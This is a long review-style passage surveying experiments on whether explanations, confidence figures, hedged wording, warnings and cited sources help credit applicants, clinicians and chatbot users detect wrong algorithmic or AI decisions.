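Credit applicants get a decision and perhaps an explanation, rather than a figure to interpret. The explanation is useful mainly if it helps them spot a mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether explanations do so in a study of 8,860 adults for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

The researchers asked each participant to imagine applying for a credit card in five cases. Each case gave the applicant's details, which participants were to treat as correct, and the lender's decision. Participants knew that the lender had used an algorithm that could make errors. They either accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for every correct answer.

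The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It handled two cases correctly, accepting one applicant and refusing another. It wrongly refused the other three:

- In one case the lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- In another the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
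- In the last it failed to consider other relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants could find the first mistake by comparing two numbers, but to find the other two they had to judge for themselves that the algorithm's reasoning was poor.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The first, a data overview, listed all the information available to the algorithm, its source and the average for past applicants, without showing which items had mattered. The overview in the accepted applicant's letter, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), had six rows, including late payments, income and total credit limit. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with the importance and effect of each. The third combined the two but still left out the factors the algorithm had ignored. The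 fourth added the exact rule, for example that the lender accepts applicants with no recent debt collection accounts or late payments.

| Share of participants who judged correctly | Data overview | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
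| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The data overview helped people challenge flawed reasoning. Of those who saw it, 77% objected to the refusal that relied on a single factor, compared with 59% of those who saw the rule. The overview also made wrong data slightly harder to spot, by 2 or 3 percentage points. This second finding deserves less weight because the researchers had planned the experiment around differences of at least 5 points, which they and their advisers considered meaningful.

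The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested directly. A wrong entry may be easier to notice in a short list. And people who know the algorithm's rule may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is a good rule. For example, an applicant who reads that the lender refuses anyone with a debt collection account, and sees that she has one, may conclude that the decision was right.

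People who saw the data overview accepted the correct refusal as often as the others did, so the results don't suggest that the overview simply made people more inclined to challenge everything. That inclination would have helped them in the study, where three of the five decisions were wrong. Mistakes are presumably much rarer in real lending, which reduces the overview's benefit. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly because the algorithm relied on one factor. If real applicants behaved like the participants, about 38 of the 50 would object after a data overview and about 30 after an explanation with the rule. In either case, roughly 60 of the 950 people refused correctly would object too.

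#### More confident and less accurate

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt better informed. Among those who saw the data overview, 62% said they had enough information, compared with 74–78% in the other groups. The other groups were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76–78%, compared with 72%), but they judged the decisions less accurately.

People who saw which factors mattered to the algorithm were better at naming the most important one, with 83–85% getting it right compared with 67% of the others. But the explanation with the rule made people less likely to know that the algorithm flagged high-risk applications for staff to review. Among those who saw it, 34% knew this, compared with 46% of those who saw the data overview.

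The UK's Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how financial firms treat their customers, requires firms to check, where appropriate, whether their communications support good outcomes. Given these results, a lender that tested its letters by asking customers whether they felt informed or could name the main factor would probably replace the data overview with an explanation that leaves customers less able to contest a bad decision.

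The researchers acknowledge limits to their findings. They used a simplified algorithm, one kind of credit and a handful of errors, and they presented every explanation as a table, whereas firms might use graphs. Their letters were not meant to show how lenders decide or write to customers. Every participant received an explanation, because people with no information could only have guessed, so the experiment compares explanations with one another and can't show how much any of them helps. Participants were also paid small amounts to judge invented applications. Someone who had actually been refused a loan might read the letter more carefully, or be too discouraged to challenge it.

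The experiment tested explanations, not confidence figures. Apart from a general warning that the algorithm could make errors, participants weren't told how uncertain the lender's estimate was or how close the applicant had come to passing. The explanation that lists factors resembles the reasons in a US adverse action notice, and it did fairly well at revealing wrong data, which is one purpose of that notice. It did worse than the data overview when the data were right but the algorithm had weighed them badly. For an applicant who missed a cut-off by three points, there may be no mistake to find, and the estimate may simply be too imprecise to settle her case.

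## What clinicians do with an AI tool's confidence

Clinicians should be better placed than loan applicants to use information about an algorithm, because they know the subject and can often examine the patient. Criterion 4 of US device law depends on clinicians' ability to review the basis for a recommendation. Since 2020, researchers have tested what clinicians do with probabilities, uncertainty scores, performance figures and cited sources. AI advice has often made them more accurate, but there is much less evidence that information about its reliability helps them reject wrong advice.

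### Skin lesions and biased models

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and 13 co-authors, reports an early, large experiment. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven conditions, first alone and then with help from an AI model that was right about 80% of the time. Seeing the model's probability for each condition raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the same model's probability that the lesion was malignant did not help. The researchers suggest that this single figure suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy, but not a choice among seven diagnoses.

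Participants changed their answers more often when the model rated its own choice far more likely than theirs. Experts gained about 13 points when they had doubted their first answer, but nothing when they had been confident in it.

This responsiveness hurt them when the model was wrong. In a test with 155 participants, the researchers altered the output so that a random wrong diagnosis got the highest probability. The median change went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and experts did worse too. The altered probabilities had no resolution, so participants could not use them to tell when an answer was wrong.

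In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could provide the warning instead. Physician's Weekly reports that 457 clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a normal model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 points with the normal model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model.

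Explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice, even though they showed what was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. In its guidance, the FDA rejected the mammogram software partly because clinicians couldn't see which facts most influenced the recommendation. Jabbour's participants could see those facts and still followed the bad advice.

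### Probabilities and uncertainty scores

Radiologists have gained less from probabilities than the skin study might suggest. In a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on chest X-rays on average. The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the researchers' explanation that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own.

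Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading raises that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI also reports 80%. If the two judgements are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rest on the same shadow, the probability is still close to 80%. Even if the AI's figure is perfectly calibrated, the radiologist needs to know how much the two judgements overlap to combine them correctly.

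#### The breast cancer study

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US health professionals, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants judged ten images without help, then ten at each of four further stages, which added the AI's diagnosis, its probabilities, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within that location. The AI was right 81% of the time.

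When the AI's confidence was below 90%, participants trusted its suggestions less (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with them less (by 0.19 points) and took longer than when they saw no confidence figure. Higher confidence made no significant difference to trust, agreement or time. Adding the tumour's location raised participants' stress without reducing the mental effort they reported.

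According to the paper's abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. The results contradict the claim about trust, and the claim about accuracy rests on a doubtful p-value. The paper reports that accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the high-confidence estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, although the two are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping the p-values removes the discrepancy, so the paper probably has them the wrong way round. If so, the study found no significant harm from high confidence, but clinicians did worse on images where the AI was unsure, perhaps because those images were harder.

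Every participant also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could account for some of the differences.

#### Other measures of uncertainty

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that gave an uncertainty score. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The scores did not prevent over-reliance, but with only five participants, the study offers little evidence on whether the scores reduced it.

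Uncertainty information can increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. Their trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 with uncertainty information and 3.2 without it, and they took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still catch the bad outlines, which neither measure shows.

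Health professionals can also misread ranges. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested software that forecasts a ward's staffing needs for the next 30 days with 95% prediction intervals. Nurses and shift planners often misread the intervals and felt less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but not if it comes from misunderstanding the range. These were staffing decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

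### Performance figures

The labelling and validation summaries that the FDA recommends mostly contain statements about the system as a whole, such as how many cases of a disease a tool detects. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested such figures with 121 US clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each clinician judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from a patient's age and symptoms. They then judged four others with a mock AI tool that gave a positive or negative diagnosis from a photo of the throat.

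The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of three versions of the tool. One showed the tool's performance figures next to those of the rapid strep test, one showed how much features such as pus or redness contributed to its output, and one showed similar past cases.

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
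| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases correctly cleared | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Strep-free cases sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Clinicians who saw the tool's performance figures identified far more strep cases than with the Centor score, but they trusted the tool less and ordered more tests for patients who didn't have strep.

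The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks. For the patients who had strep, the Centor score gave a likelihood of only 11% to 17%. A clinician who has to choose yes or no at those odds should say no, so the 10% in the table partly reflects clinicians reading a probability correctly. By contrast, the researchers set the AI to give a definite answer that was always right, so the experiment can't show whether performance figures help clinicians catch errors. No group saw the AI's answer alone, and the three versions did about equally well at identifying strep, so the figures may have added nothing to the diagnosis.

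Some clinicians want accuracy figures for the AI tools they use. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had introduced an AI tool for sorting chest X-rays. One wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the standard the tool was measured against. Another had heard at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and felt reassured that an X-ray the tool classified as normal probably was normal.

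That doctor needed to know how often the tool's normal results were correct, which sensitivity does not measure. In the clinic's earlier validation, the tool detected 93.2% of abnormal X-rays, but only 91.3% of the X-rays it called normal were normal. During about ten weeks in 2025, it called 177 X-rays normal, and at the same rate about 15 of them would have been abnormal. Radiologists still checked every image, so the clinic did not depend on the doctor's interpretation. A tool used without that check would need to display the 91.3% figure where doctors would see it.

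*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which physicians brought up the software's reliability and validation. One radiologist complained that the software would never say it didn't know, which is a request for a statement of uncertainty about the individual case.

### Asking clinicians to judge the tool

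If clinicians don't make good use of a confidence figure, a simpler approach is to ask them to judge the AI's reliability themselves. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians from one Japanese hospital department. Each physician read 20 case histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

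The prompted physicians got 41.5% of the cases right and the unprompted physicians 46%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.55 fewer correct answers out of 20 with the prompt to 0.75 more, so the prompt could have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points or raised it by about 4.

The researchers had planned the study to detect a gain of 15 points, which is a lot to expect from one extra question. With ten physicians per group and the variation the researchers assumed, a study would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 63 physicians per group. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit or a substantial harm remains possible.

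The physicians answered the extra question correctly 61.5% of the time. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, they recognised this in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they recognised this in only 36 of 100. The prompt gave them no information about the tool, so they mostly assumed that the list was complete.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

General-purpose assistants and medical chatbots increasingly cite sources, which seem to give clinicians a basis they could review. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer a question and cite passages.

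Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The researchers then used the two measures of appropriate reliance described earlier to examine decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

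| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the sources looked weak, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source looked supportive. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

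The sources did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where at least two of the three found a supportive source, and on 66% of the others. These percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers had a source that seemed to support them. A clinician who rejected every answer without a supportive source would have caught the other 13 errors but also rejected 25 correct answers.

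#### What this means for Criterion 4

CORA's format resembles the FDA's example of acceptable software, which ranks cancer drugs and gives clinicians the study reports. The experiment partly supports the FDA's approach, since physicians who could see the sources improved overall and rejected most of the poorly supported errors. But under the FDA's criterion, the safeguard is the opportunity to review, and physicians did poorly at catching errors that came with plausible sources.

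In some ways the physicians reviewed more carefully than they would at work. They had to rate every source before giving a final answer, and the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and left out questions with more than five sources. But the physicians had less than two minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. A specialist with a day to decide might catch more errors.

A developer that tested only average accuracy could easily miss the problem, because a system like CORA would show a gain of nearly 12 points. Usability tests should therefore include some wrong recommendations with plausible sources. Chanda and colleagues also want developers to report results separately for cases where the system is wrong.

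The study's figures on this are rough, because only 48 decisions involved a wrong answer from CORA and a right one from the physician. The researchers also did not control how supportive the sources were. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so part of the overall gain may come from physicians taking a second look.

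### Accuracy, trust and the positive findings

The best evidence for showing probabilities still comes from studies of skin lesions. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians saw a newer model's probabilities for the same seven kinds of lesion, and their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The least skilled gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled 6. But neither this study nor the 2020 one reports a comparison with clinicians who saw only the model's preferred diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the probabilities helped more than the diagnosis alone would have. The newer model alone was right 81% of the time, about as often as the clinicians it helped.

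*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, and concludes that this research is growing but methodologically fragile. Across the studies, heatmaps and similar explanations, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI, improved clinicians' opinions of a tool more clearly than their decisions. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had better results on both in several studies.

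Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, found only six relevant studies and rated the certainty of the main clinical findings as low or very low. They warn against treating accuracy, testing and confidence as one outcome. In one of the six, a randomised trial with 50 clinicians, those using GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the clinicians with conventional resources, so the clinicians given GPT-4 made little use of its stronger performance.

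In other experiments, clinicians' confidence and accuracy did not rise together. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident in their decisions with an AI tool, but not significantly more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not, but their confidence was not related to whether the software was right.

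Some clinicians trust AI too little rather than too much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time, while those who were initially right kept their answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. A warning that made this group more cautious about AI advice would do more harm than good. Experience also made a difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, where 20 radiology residents saw risk estimates from a language model. The odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for beginners.

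Clinicians' reliance on a tool also changes as they use it, which a single-session experiment can't measure. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

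The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the tool was, or that they stopped checking. Follow-up scans offer limited evidence on which is true. After a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, 54% of scans within the next 30 days led both the radiologist and the tool to find no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some of the clots.

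## What users of chatbots do with warnings and hedged answers

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a pension usually know less about the subject than a clinician reading an AI's diagnosis. They also get less information about how reliable the tool is, mostly just a fixed warning below the conversation and any hedging in the answer. Researchers have tested whether fuller warnings, hedged wording or marks on particular claims would help users more. Many of these experiments used medical questions, and none used financial ones.

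### The warning that AI can make mistakes

ChatGPT and Gemini show a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this sentence with a much fuller warning in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. One group of 116 people saw only the standard sentence. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. For some people the cards covered the general risks of language models, and for others they covered health risks. Some also read how the models work. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with answers from GPT-5.2.

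Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the standard sentence and 2.73 with the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no significant difference. Participants' average confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions was 3.97 with the standard sentence and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

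Participants answered two factual questions about language models before the experiment, and the cards' effects depended on how much they knew. Among those who saw only the standard sentence, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident in judging when to use them. The paper's estimates imply that the cards lowered trust by roughly 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and by 0.1 among people who got both right. Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot fell by about half a point in the first group and rose by about a quarter of a point in the second.

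Lower confidence may be an improvement in someone who knows little about the tool, but the experiment can't confirm that, because participants didn't have to judge whether an answer was correct. Professionals hadn't checked the five GPT-5.2 answers either, so the average trust of 2.73 might be too low or still too high. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the standard sentence has any effect.

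The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition. For emotional companionship, however, participants preferred the chatbot regardless of which warning they had seen.

### Hedged answers

A hedge applies to a single answer, so it can in principle help users decide which answers to doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that they were unlikely to answer unaided. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions, and they could use any other source. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in half of the AI's answers, and another saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

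People who saw the first-person hedges were less confident in the AI, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

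The hedges improved people's accuracy even though the researchers assigned them at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that people did better because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, which were very common in this experiment. Suppose a user gets 65% of such questions right when she looks them up herself. If the AI is right half the time, looking up an answer instead of copying it raises her chance of being right by 15 percentage points. If the AI is right 83% of the time, as GPT-5 was on Tahermazandarani and colleagues' exam questions, doing so would lower her chance by 18 points.

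#### Strong, medium and weak wording

The exact phrase used to express confidence strongly affects how people respond to an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a trivia task relied on answers that came with different expressions of confidence. The table gives some of these expressions.

| Wording | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
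| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be a difference of four judgements, but the gap between the weak and strong phrases is far too large to be chance. The task was a simulation without real model answers, so people had little besides the phrase to judge by, which probably exaggerated its effect.

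In the same study, chat models' most common hedge was "I'm not sure", which appeared 2,338 times. If users react to it in real conversations similarly to how they did in the trivia task, they will discard most of the answers that include it, many of them correct.

#### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Poelitz and colleagues ran a puzzle experiment in which only 36% of the AI's placements were correct. It showed that hedges help people find errors only if the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers. The results for each kind of message also show how much people gain from a clear description of the piece the AI placed.

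| What the AI's message contained | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 78% | 79% |
| Original wording and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus hedges on some of the wrong placements only | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |

About half of the total improvement came from the description, which contained no hedge. It let people compare the piece the AI had chosen with the one the instructions asked for.

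The model's own uncertainty was used to add hedges to 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements. People accepted the 13 correct placements that had a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description. They accepted the wrong placements that had no hedge 62% of the time, compared with 56% with the description alone. That last difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people take the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer is safe.

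### What readers infer from fluent text

Many answers contain no hedge, and readers then judge from the wording whether they are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to academic multiple-choice questions or trivia, each with the model's explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

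The questions were deliberately chosen to vary in difficulty, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at spotting errors in it.

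A second experiment with 179 of the participants varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose in that order for all three models. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation. Estimates also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

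Written explanations helped people with the law school logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, but a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the argument. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked the knowledge to check an explanation of physics or law, and readers of medical and financial answers are more often in that position. The researchers suggest that model training contributes to the problem because it rewards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

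#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" on its least confident answers and "I am sure" on its most confident ones. They did this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so no participant used such a system. In these ratings, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. People who used a matched system for weeks might learn to trust its wording more, or might stop noticing it.

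Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants estimated the chance that the model was right and then gave their own answer, which matched the model's in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change this.

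Participants in the experiment who correctly doubted an answer still had three other options and little idea which was right. A patient who doubts a chatbot's answer about a drug can ask a pharmacist, so the experiment may understate how much well-placed hedges help in ordinary life.

### Marks on particular claims

An answer can name the right drug and the wrong dose, and a single hedge doesn't show which part to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested more specific ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people who had university degrees but didn't work in medicine. They answered eight difficult medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could open the links in each answer or search the web. A quarter of the participants were shown no information about uncertainty. The others saw either one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage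 for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model had been least certain of when it generated them.

None of the marks improved accuracy. Participants answered 66% of the questions correctly without marks, 65% with shaded words, 65% with marked steps and 62% with a single percentage, and the differences were not significant. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

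Participants who saw marked steps opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. With marks, they searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Without marks, the two rates did not differ significantly. The marks therefore seem mainly to have saved people searches when the AI was right. The paper interprets the results less favorably, concluding that people relied on the marks instead of checking.

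People who saw steps marked as uncertain still agreed with 52% of the AI's wrong answers, the same share as people who saw no marks, and they were no quicker. Finding the error was hard even for those who looked. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. The researchers recorded whether people searched but not what they searched for, so it is unknown whether they looked up the claims marked as uncertain.

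#### Confidence labels and what people think they mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler labels in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 US adults who use generative AI saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg. The answers came with a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence on how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

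The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence statement, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. Uninformative confidence statements therefore affected people's judgement as much as the answer's correctness did, though both effects were small.

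The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. The type of label no longer affected trust, which rose by 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. A firm that overstates its chatbot's confidence may therefore lose more trust when users discover the errors, but someone who takes a wrong dose or saves too little for 20 years may not discover them in time.

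Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about what a confidence figure would mean to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer and she didn't need to. A calibrated figure of 85% would mislead her, because she would skip checking an answer that had a 15% chance of being wrong.

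### Checking in real conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and some see a search box beside the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examines 489,283 real exchanges from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those replies.

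Users asked for evidence or confirmation slightly more often after hedged answers. The ratio of replies that asked for either to replies that carried on was 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. For example, if 10 replies ask for every 100 that carry on, about 11 would ask after a hedged answer. The ratio was 23% higher after answers that suggested checking, so advice to verify may prompt more checking than an expression of doubt. But chatbots may give that advice mostly on subjects that people would check anyway, and the conversations don't show whether users looked something up elsewhere.

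A chatbot's answer can easily sound well sourced without giving users a source to check. About 32% of answers in the saved conversations invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is smaller, because the method for detecting appeals to authority produced false positives and the saved conversations don't preserve every source users saw.

### From medical questions to financial ones

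The effect of confident or hesitant wording appeared with medical questions, academic questions, trivia and puzzles, so it probably holds for financial questions too. The effect of long explanations probably also holds for financial questions, although the experiments that found it covered only academic questions and trivia.

The gain in accuracy that Kim and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to financial forecasts. Their questions had definite answers that participants could look up. A saver who doubts a chatbot can also look up how much she can put into a pension this year. But if she doubts its estimate that $400,000 will last 30 years, a search will mostly lead her to other calculators that use different assumptions. A hedge might make her less sure of the estimate without giving her a better one.

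People may also be less wary of a financial projection than of medical advice. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw some statement of confidence rated the accuracy of the dosage answers at 3.60 and the physics calculations at 3.75, although half the versions of each had deliberately been made wrong. A retirement projection is more like the physics calculation because it has a formula and a definite result. In a separate survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 72% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about financial planning, and 79% said the same for health. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways they checked its answers.

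## Which of these rules reach general-purpose assistants

Robo-advisers, sepsis alerts and credit scores each belong to a category that some regulator supervises. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on any subject, so whether a rule applies can depend on what the user asks, what the provider has claimed about the product and who runs the service.

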